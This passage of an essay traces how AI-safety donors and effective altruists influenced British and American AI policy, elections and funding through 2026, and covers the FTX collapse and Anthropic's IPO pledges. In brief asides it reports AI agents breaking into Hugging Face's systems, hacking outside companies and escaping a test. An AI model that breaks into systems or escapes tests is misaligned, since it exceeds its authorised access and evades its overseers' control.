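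That month Boris Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, said that the average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity, at about 200,000 years old, is the equivalent of a sixteen-year-old. The advance text from the UK government credits Ord with the line that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Sandberg counts the quotation among FHI's policy successes. It shows that somebody in Downing Street knew *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, but Johnson was speaking about climate change and used Ord's line to support a policy he already had.

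At the UN, Ord contributed to the 2020 *Human Development Report* and advised the Secretary-General's office on future generations and existential risk. In 2021 the Secretary-General proposed a special envoy for future generations, and in 2024 the member states adopted a declaration on the subject. The declaration isn't binding, and environmental campaigners had been asking for something similar for decades. Ord may have influenced the wording, but most of the evidence for FHI's work at the UN comes from FHI itself.

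### Bletchley and the AI Security Institute

Several of FHI's junior researchers were temporarily lent to the British government to advise on technology policy. In such an arrangement, the department gets expertise it would struggle to hire, and the researcher learns how officials make decisions. Sandberg doesn't name these researchers or link them to any decision. There is clearer evidence about researchers who later joined the government as staff.

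In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to a taskforce on the most capable AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just written in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI", chaired it. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on its advisory board. Jade Leung, who had worked on FHI's governance team and co-written "Future Proof", joined the staff from OpenAI.

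Some of the ideas had the same origin. The government called the models that worried it "frontier AI". In July 2023 Leung, Markus Anderljung and Jess Whittlestone, who had all co-written "Future Proof", helped write a widely read paper proposing safety standards and government oversight for frontier models. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up a "Frontier Model Forum" the same month, so ministers were getting the term from companies as well as researchers.

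The taskforce helped prepare the summit that Sunak held that November at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

The institute tests advanced models, often before companies release them. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting technical experts for less than companies would pay them. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The institute is the strongest British example of a government creating and funding the kind of institution the AI-risk community wanted.

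It is hard to say how much of this the community caused. ChatGPT had made AI a front-page subject, Hinton and Bengio were warning the public, and the heads of the leading companies had met Sunak in person. Like Muehlhauser's bioethicists, FHI's former staff seem to have already studied the questions for years when a government suddenly needed experts. Without them, Sunak might still have created an institute, but its staff would probably have had to learn the subject first.

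In September 2026 the government promoted Leung to vice-chair of the institute and made her security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). People also leave government for donor-funded work. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at the institute before starting Resolution with Coefficient Giving's money. Someone in Leung's position no longer has to seek access to government, though she now answers to ministers with other priorities.

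Ministers haven't given the institute any legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it can't compel a company to hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. This gives it an obvious reason not to antagonise them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

### Georgetown, the White House and computer chips

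Jason Matheny's career connects most of the organisations involved in the United States. He worked at FHI early on, and in 2007 he published a journal article on reducing the risk of human extinction. He then joined IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and directed it from 2015 to 2018. He therefore had a reputation in Washington before Open Philanthropy funded any institution for him to run.

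In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with Matheny as its first director. By 2021 the total had reached $97 million, almost all of the centre's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown is a short drive from the White House and trains many American diplomats and security officials. CSET's researchers mostly wrote about China, computer chips and the supply of AI talent, so officials could use their work without having an opinion about superintelligence.

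Matheny left for the Biden White House in March 2021 and held senior posts in both the National Security Council and the science office. There he hired Benjamin Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. He did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to the federal government. Documents the Examiner obtained show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month. Critics of such arrangements tend to leave out that taxpayers paid in the end.

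Buchanan helped restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the policy. The first big controls came in October 2022, four months after Matheny left the White House. People from a donor-funded centre clearly contributed to this decision, so it is better evidence of influence than any testimony or speech.

It is weaker evidence that the donors' worries about AI catastrophe led to the chip export controls. Security officials in both parties wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programmes, and many of them had never heard of effective altruism. The Examiner reports that some people see a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021 and the company later supported the controls. It also acknowledges that donors often back people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the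 Examiner that he followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Trump administration rescinded one of the Biden-era export rules in 2025.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny became head of RAND in 2022. RAND, a think tank, has advised the American military since the 1940s and gets most of its income from the government. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it about $16 million for work on the risks of advanced AI and other emerging technologies. The grant was a small part of RAND's budget, but it paid for AI-risk research at an institution that officials had trusted for decades.

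In October 2023 Matheny told a staff meeting that RAND's analyses had informed export controls and "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes the remark. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Section 4 required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about the training and the results of their safety tests. This rule applied only to models trained with more computing power than any public model was then known to have used. Section 4 also required a federal standards agency to write guidelines for developing AI safely.

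Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for the order, especially for section 4. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, raised the report in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to another Senate committee in September 2023.

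Cruz's comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed, when work on such a long order must have been well under way, so he may have been recommending measures he knew the White House already favoured. The drafts are much stronger evidence. If Politico's account is right, a think tank supplied written material for a presidential order while taking money from a donor who wanted such rules.

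RAND's spokespeople played down its role, saying that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions and that Matheny himself had no part in crafting the order. Jeffrey Hiday said in RAND's defence that it exists to research the important topics of the day and share that research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). An AI researcher disagreed, in remarks to Politico that Liberty Nation repeats. The researcher distinguished helping an administration write down its own priorities from being the "initial recommender" of key provisions, and called the latter an "influence operation".

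That is a reasonable limit, but few think tanks keep to it, because they exist mainly to suggest policies to governments. The lack of disclosure is a better complaint, since readers of the order could not have known who drafted parts of it or who was funding the drafters.

Cruz's letter is unreliable in other ways. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He described Matheny as a current member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but Matheny had stepped down in December 2023. He also presented the order as a scheme to censor Americans, while the provisions he attributed to RAND were mainly about testing and reporting.

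The order is the clearest American case of the network's ideas becoming government policy. It lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, a few well-placed advisers can influence one quickly, and the next president can cancel it as fast.

Matheny's academic standing, government experience and donor funding reinforced one another. His time at IARPA made him a credible director for a new centre, and Open Philanthropy's grant let him hire people such as Buchanan, whom he then brought into government. As head of RAND, he could give the research the backing of a trusted institution. Donors paid for two of these steps, but that does not show that they bought his influence, because the intelligence agencies had already promoted him.

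### Fellows in Congress

Donors also funded people early in their careers. Former CSET researcher Remco Zwetsloot founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits people with technical knowledge and places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or more. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. RAND hosted some fellows, and Matheny sat on Horizon's board.

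Few members of Congress have anyone on their staff who understands machine learning, so they welcome an extra expert who costs them nothing. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarises Politico's findings from that October. More than a dozen fellows were working on AI policy in Washington. Senate leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators for help with AI legislation, and all three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies that build advanced models. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and two congressional committees that deal with AI.

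Politico's sources complained most often about a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its fellows were advising the people who might regulate both companies. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Some critics also feared that talk of distant catastrophes would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

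Deborah Raji, an AI researcher who studies how to hold companies accountable, objected to the policy itself. In comments reported by The New American, she argued that only a few rich companies could meet the terms of a licence, so licensing would entrench their lead. Her argument would be a good one even if nobody had funded the fellows. Licensing might still be justified if the models are dangerous enough, but Raji and Open Philanthropy disagreed about whether they are.

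Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. But a funder that helped create a programme and pays most of its costs has influence over it even if it doesn't choose the fellows.

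Private funding of government staff predates Horizon. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid the chief of staff of the White House science office while he worked in that office. Companies also lobby directly. By Lazzaro's count, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Horizon's first group of fellows cost about a twentieth of that, though a fellow working in a senator's office hears things that a lobbyist doesn't.

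Nobody has shown that a Horizon fellow changed a law. Neither Blumenthal's licensing plan nor any other broad federal law on advanced AI passed during those years. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. But Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, and its figure measures only the fellows' careers. Horizon was likely to work slowly anyway, by producing officials who might be influential ten years later, as the Federalist Society had done with law students.

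### Spending on elections

Fellows and think tanks can only advise politicians, who may care more about keeping their seats than about that advice. In August 2025 investors and executives in the AI industry started Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These campaign committees can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supported light regulation and a single national law that would override state rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

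Supporters of regulation responded with groups of their own. The largest is Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has given $40 million to an associated nonprofit, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates. One donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, is active in New York's effective altruism community. He feared that politicians would stop talking about AI if only the industry had money to spend.

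Eliosoff's worry had some basis, because the cryptocurrency industry had used the same method in 2024. Its super PAC collected a huge sum and spent it against a few opponents, and other candidates noticed. A campaign group can therefore affect policy without changing many votes, if politicians believe it might target them next.

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most powerful AI models. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but the industry didn't get a friendlier candidate, because Lasher had also campaigned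 on AI safety.

Both networks spent much less on contested races after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to general-election contests that either party might win. By then many voters were angry about data centres and afraid for their jobs, and the industry's support could hurt a candidate. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate, but her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and she lost.

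Kate Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sets out who paid for each group and how it did in November:

| Group | Main backers | General-election record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost the three competitive races it picked; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and researchers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
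| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that the safety groups had "won big" while the industry's groups had failed. He edits Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, but less sympathetic observers reached similar conclusions about the industry. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in competitive races had supported losing candidates.

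The results don't show that the safety groups' money worked. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nearly all the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Public First's record is the most revealing because it supported both parties. Of the candidates Gage names as backed by Public First, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. That is what one would expect in a Democratic landslide if the money had made no difference. In one Florida district, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

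It is also unclear how much voters cared about the risks that had worried FHI. In one poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people named corruption, the cost of living and other issues. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. Voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, but some may have been worried about electricity bills rather than extinction.

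University standing counted for little in this campaign. The safety groups had money from AI companies, warnings from AI companies' own employees, and a public that had become suspicious of the industry. Some politicians had also read the arguments themselves, for example in *AI 2027*. Coefficient Giving had funded safety organisations for years and helped to create the network that the campaigners drew on. This is one reason President Trump's allies have begun to attack effective altruists by name.

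The election has given supporters of regulation better access to Congress, but it has not yet led to a new federal law. Hashim predicts that one will pass in early 2027 and will require testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He also thinks members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry's money. On the morning after the election, he thought Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need. President Trump would also have to sign the bill.

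## Has reliance on a few donors damaged the credibility their money bought?

Some critics believe that donors created the concern about AI catastrophe and that their money simply bought the institutes, think tanks and congressional fellows. Others accept that the concern is sincere but distrust people who depend on so few fortunes. This second complaint has been harder to dismiss since 2022, when one of those fortunes turned out to rest on fraud, and the newest and largest fortune comes from an AI company.

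### Did donors manufacture the worry?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes about panics over technology, argued in 2023 that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on an AI existential-risk "ecosystem". In her view, donors paid for enough institutes, open letters and surveys to make a fringe fear look like a widespread scientific concern.

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres object more to the ideas than to the amount of money behind them. In a 2024 paper, they group effective altruism and longtermism with other utopian movements, such as the Extropians, and trace them all back to twentieth-century eugenics. They think the people racing to build superhuman AI and the people warning about it share an ideology and many rich backers. In MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, Gebru calls it "very strange" to conclude that doing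 the most good means working on artificial general intelligence while people are starving.

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) makes a more careful criticism, based on interviews about three of the movement's causes. In tropical medicine, effective altruists mostly paid for more of the treatments doctors already knew about, such as deworming pills. With lab-grown meat, they backed a technology that barely existed. In AI safety, they also set out to produce the experts. Karnofsky decided that no existing field had the relevant expertise, and Open Philanthropy then paid people to acquire it. One interviewee admitted that the main advocates for the movement's causes had no professional background in them, and that "everybody is self-taught". Gieryn might have called this funding boundary-work, because it helps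 decide who counts as an expert, and the funder can later cite those experts.

The largest donors, though, arrived too late to have invented the argument about AI risk. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, Yudkowsky co-founded the institute now called MIRI in 2000, and Bostrom published his paperclip example in 2003. Karnofsky refused to recommend MIRI in 2012 and changed his mind only after *Superintelligence*. But Thiel and Martin had been paying some of the bills for years by then, and without them MIRI and FHI might not have lasted long enough to persuade anyone.

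Many people also worry about AI without receiving grants to do so. Geoffrey Hinton left a job at Google to warn about it. Most of the researchers who gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in Grace's surveys had no particular interest in AI risk, although the community's donors paid for the surveys. Outside the community, financial incentives could even discourage concern. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he spent more time on AI safety, "I would stop getting funding", and he could support fewer students.

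Donors probably influenced how much attention existential risk got more than whether people believed in it. When the London survey asked researchers for their greatest worry, only 3% named existential risk, yet there are institutes and fellowships devoted to it. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told MIT Technology Review that a few funders with "a very particular ideology" select the ideas that appeal to them, whether or not they mean to. He said researchers who want to advance have to speak the funders' language. Kemp was describing his own field, since one of his centre's founders, Jaan Tallinn, was a rich donor.

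The funders reply that they backed a neglected problem early, and that anyone who does so will at first supply most of its money. This explains well how the concentration arose, but it is a weaker excuse for keeping it now that presidents and senators argue about AI. In October 2025 the organisation now called Coefficient Giving conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the concession and discloses that Coefficient is the publication's main funder. The donors have often paid for the journalism that covers the dispute over them.

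### FTX

In early 2022 the AI safety field seemed about to get a second funder as rich as Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to earn money and give it away, as effective altruists had advised people with the right talents to do. He said he would eventually give away 99% of his fortune. His FTX Future Fund was meant to protect humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI and Open Philanthropy, ran the fund, and William MacAskill advised it.

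Bankman-Fried planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of that year. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments, including one to a Cornell academic for research on AI alignment, and by September it had committed about $160 million. It is less clear how much of this money reached recipients, because the total counts commitments and the fund could not pay all of them. The fund had also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI, but it collapsed before the competition closed.

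Bankman-Fried's money was already causing suspicion before anyone knew about his fraud. In spring 2022, a political committee he had set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's FHI, in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Flynn talked about preparing for pandemics while one was under way, but few local people had met him, and he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. One voter called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Flynn lost, and his time at Oxford evidently did little to reassure people who saw the advertisements and wondered who was paying for them.

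In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange could not repay them because Bankman-Fried had diverted their deposits to his own trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned within days and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. Some organisations had already made plans around that money, and others, including Lightcone, had received it and then faced demands from the bankruptcy estate. Effective Ventures agreed to repay about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX that year. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

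The scandal embarrassed effective altruists because Bankman-Fried had been the movement's "standard bearer" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*) and its leaders had vouched for him. They had advised others on which charities to trust, but misjudged their own second-largest donor. They had also overestimated their resources. 80,000 Hours had put the money committed to the movement's causes by 2021 at $46 billion, but much of that was the market value of two men's fortunes, and one of those fortunes soon vanished.

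FTX's collapse did less damage to the ideas about AI. Six months later, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk, and within a year Britain had held a summit on the subject. Ministers could cite Hinton or Bengio without mentioning effective altruism. The lasting effect was that the field depended even more on Moskovitz and Tuna for money. In 2024 they stopped supporting rationalist projects, which showed how quickly a single household could change what got funded.

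### Anthropic's fortune

The next large source of money came from the safety community itself. Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) say the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists. The company now has more than 5,000 employees.

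Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. It sold 980 million of them at $83 each. The sale brought in $81.3 billion, a record, and the price implied that the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out how much of this the company, its employees and its founders have promised to charity. At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, the promises were worth roughly this much:

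| Source | Value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $74 billion | No timetable for giving it away |
| Shares pledged by employees | $21 billion | Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching of those pledges | $49 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Not legally binding; restrictions on sale last up to a year |

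In January, Dario Amodei explained the founders' pledge as a response to inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026). The seven founders' estimated wealth at the time implied a pledge of about $21 billion. Transformer put it at $37.8 billion in March, and *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put it at twice that in October. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives $112 billion at the listing price. The promise hardly changed over those ten months, but its value rose more than fivefold and could fall just as quickly. Anthropic's own filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled who will receive the money or when.

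Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects roughly $40 billion a year, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends, if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Coefficient invites rich donors to give through it, so Berger has a reason to be optimistic.

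Much of this money will probably go to other causes. Peter Singer called it a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty, and some of Anthropic's first gifts went to a food bank and a homeless shelter near its headquarters. But AI safety is a small field, and even 5% of Berger's $40 billion would give it $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expects to commit to the field in 2026.

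The FTX comparison is only partly fair. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics, notes that Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately, so no bankruptcy court should demand the donations back even if the company fails. (Kaufman has given money to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.) But a crash in AI shares would shrink the pledges, perhaps just after nonprofits had hired staff in expectation of them. Unlike FTX's cryptocurrency money, Anthropic's also comes from the industry that many of the likely recipients are supposed to watch.

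### Paying one's own inspectors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. The February 2026 version recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, led work on that version. He wrote on LessWrong that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviews.

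Such donations could distort the field even if every donor is sincere. An employee who thinks Anthropic is doing good will naturally prefer a group that helps it test its models to one that wants it to stop. Together, these gifts could leave the groups that help with testing much richer than those that want a halt, and the richer groups would then train more people and advise more governments. Transformer expects little of the money to reach MIRI or PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI's American director, Holly Elmore, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient could have had other reasons for turning down a protest group, and an outsider cannot easily tell which one applied.

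Nonprofits have made different arrangements to protect their independence:

- METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major decisions about risk. It says that in practice it has been stricter than this and has turned down donations.
- Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from these companies' employees when Transformer looked into it in March.

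METR's rule is the easiest for an outsider to trust, but only an organisation with other donors can afford it. Even those donors' money may be less independent of AI companies than it looks, since Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. Stan makes a related point about Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face in July. Redwood depends on Coefficient, which expects the next wave of donations to come from AI companies' shares, so outside scrutiny of AI companies could shrink whenever their share prices fall.

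Effective altruists are no longer sure whom Anthropic speaks for. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center has itself received grants from Open Philanthropy, and three years earlier it persuaded Dario Amodei to sign its statement on extinction. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new statement also accuses Anthropic of promoting self-improving AI to investors, dropping its promises to pause development unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

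Anthropic replied that it wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially. This is a serious argument, because if powerful AI is coming anyway, a cautious developer near the front can do research on the newest models and set an example that rivals have to match. The signatories doubt that such a developer will stay cautious once it has rivals and shareholders. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". More than 100 people, including former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, protested outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing.

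The list of signatories is useful evidence about how much control donors have. It includes scientists, public intellectuals and some people who want AI built as fast as possible. It also includes Nate Soares of MIRI; Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Russell's Berkeley centre; and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, which started this year with Coefficient as its only funder. All three organisations have received millions from Moskovitz and Tuna, yet their leaders condemned a company in which Moskovitz had invested. Émile Torres, who has spent years attacking the movement that funded these groups, also signed.

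So the donors have not silenced the people they fund. That may become harder to sustain after spring 2027, when Anthropic's employees can sell their shares and nonprofits that criticise the company may risk losing donations. One could test this in a few years by comparing the budgets of groups that want binding limits on AI companies with those of groups whose advice the companies can ignore. Connor Williams already thinks the movement has failed. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the day after the statement appeared, Williams (2026) called for "humanists" to take the lead instead.

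### The administration's attack

Some effective altruists were accusing Anthropic of recklessness while the Trump administration was accusing it of spreading fear. By September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies in a series of incidents, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had all called for slower AI development. In response, President Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax," and compared fears of AI to his own impeachments.

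President Trump's officials looked for someone to blame. In the middle of the month, the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, formerly the president's chief adviser on AI, included organisations with links to effective altruism in what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to bully the military. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes the posts as part of a wider campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

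The administration's stated reason was that the regulation effective altruists want would slow American companies and let Chinese ones overtake them. This is a disagreement about policy, and a person could hold the administration's view without thinking anyone is a cultist. Forlini suggests the administration also feared that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies had pushed up.

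The following week, a memo from an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. It focused less on China. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes its claim that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot".

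Some of the memo's details are true, but it exaggerates them. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, ran Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei advised it and signed the pledge to give away 10% of his income. But Ord and MacAskill founded the movement, in Oxford, and neither Dario nor Daniela identifies as an effective altruist. The claim about a pipeline is another version of the charge that donors manufactured the concern about AI risk. That charge is hard to reconcile with the events of September, when Altman and Musk were asking for much the same thing even though both had fallen out with people close to the movement.

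Anthropic has mostly responded by distancing itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said of the label last year, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, called it "not a theme of the organization". These denials are hard to accept in full. Co-founder Ben Mann wrote a 2019 post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", and nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early this year. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

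Supporters of effective altruism have been more willing to defend it. Abi Olvera, a former diplomat, complains in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that critics judge the movement by its loudest minority. The charities the movement recommends have saved an estimated 340,000 lives, mostly young children's, and its money helped pay for the final trial of a malaria vaccine. Olvera adds that most people in AI safety work on practical matters such as cybersecurity and computer chips, and that many joined because they care about AI and have no interest in the rest of the movement. MacAskill himself found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disappointing.

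This is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists care more about shrimp than about people. It is a weaker answer to the charge about AI, because a movement that saves children from malaria can still be wrong about AI. Olvera also defends effective altruism partly by disowning Yudkowsky's wing, and suspects some of that wing's members of overstating their certainty to get people to act. That may be true, but the evidence is Olvera's own conversations. Politicians who can't tell the two wings apart are also unlikely to treat one more gently because it has criticised the other.

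The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. A Politico poll in September found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini reports that hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the campaign began. The cause is hard to identify, because the campaign had started only days or weeks earlier and people were also hearing about rogue AI agents and warnings from the companies' own leaders. "Moderate risk" is vague, and a person who picks it may not expect to die. But if nearly two-thirds of the country shares a fear, calling it the obsession of a small movement is no longer much use, wherever people first heard of it.

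### A target with an address

Effective altruism has more registered charities, named leaders and published accounts than the rationalists do, and its critics have used all of these. For example, in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) examined an open letter of 28 July in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow down automated AI research. Wang used donation records, professional profiles and the organisations' own lists of supporters to trace the staff and funders of two nonprofits that helped organise the letter. The article appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded.

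The connections are real, but they don't show the "premeditated effort" that Wang alleges. For example, one nonprofit's leader, Page Hedley, worked in 2024 and 2025 for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund had collapsed more than a year before Hedley worked there. Hedley also had an account on the EA Forum and had spoken at a conference in 2016. Most people who have worked on AI safety for ten years would have a similar record, whether or not anyone was coordinating them. The letter came within a week of the disclosure that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped from a test, which gave the employees their own reason to sign.

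Wang could do this research because the organisations publish so much. Coefficient has a public database of grants, the charities file accounts, and the movement surveys its members and publishes the results, so reporters and officials can say how many are white, male and left-wing. A few hundred pseudonymous people on LessWrong provide much less information, and they have no grant to lose or chief executive for a president to insult.

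The rationalists were diffuse, but this did not protect them from ridicule. Strangers have judged them by the Zizians and by whatever the oddest person at a party believed, and the community had no official body that could convincingly disown either. The memo took its names from the institutions, but its references to shrimp come from the sort of argument that effective altruists have on an open forum, where anyone can watch them follow a line of reasoning.

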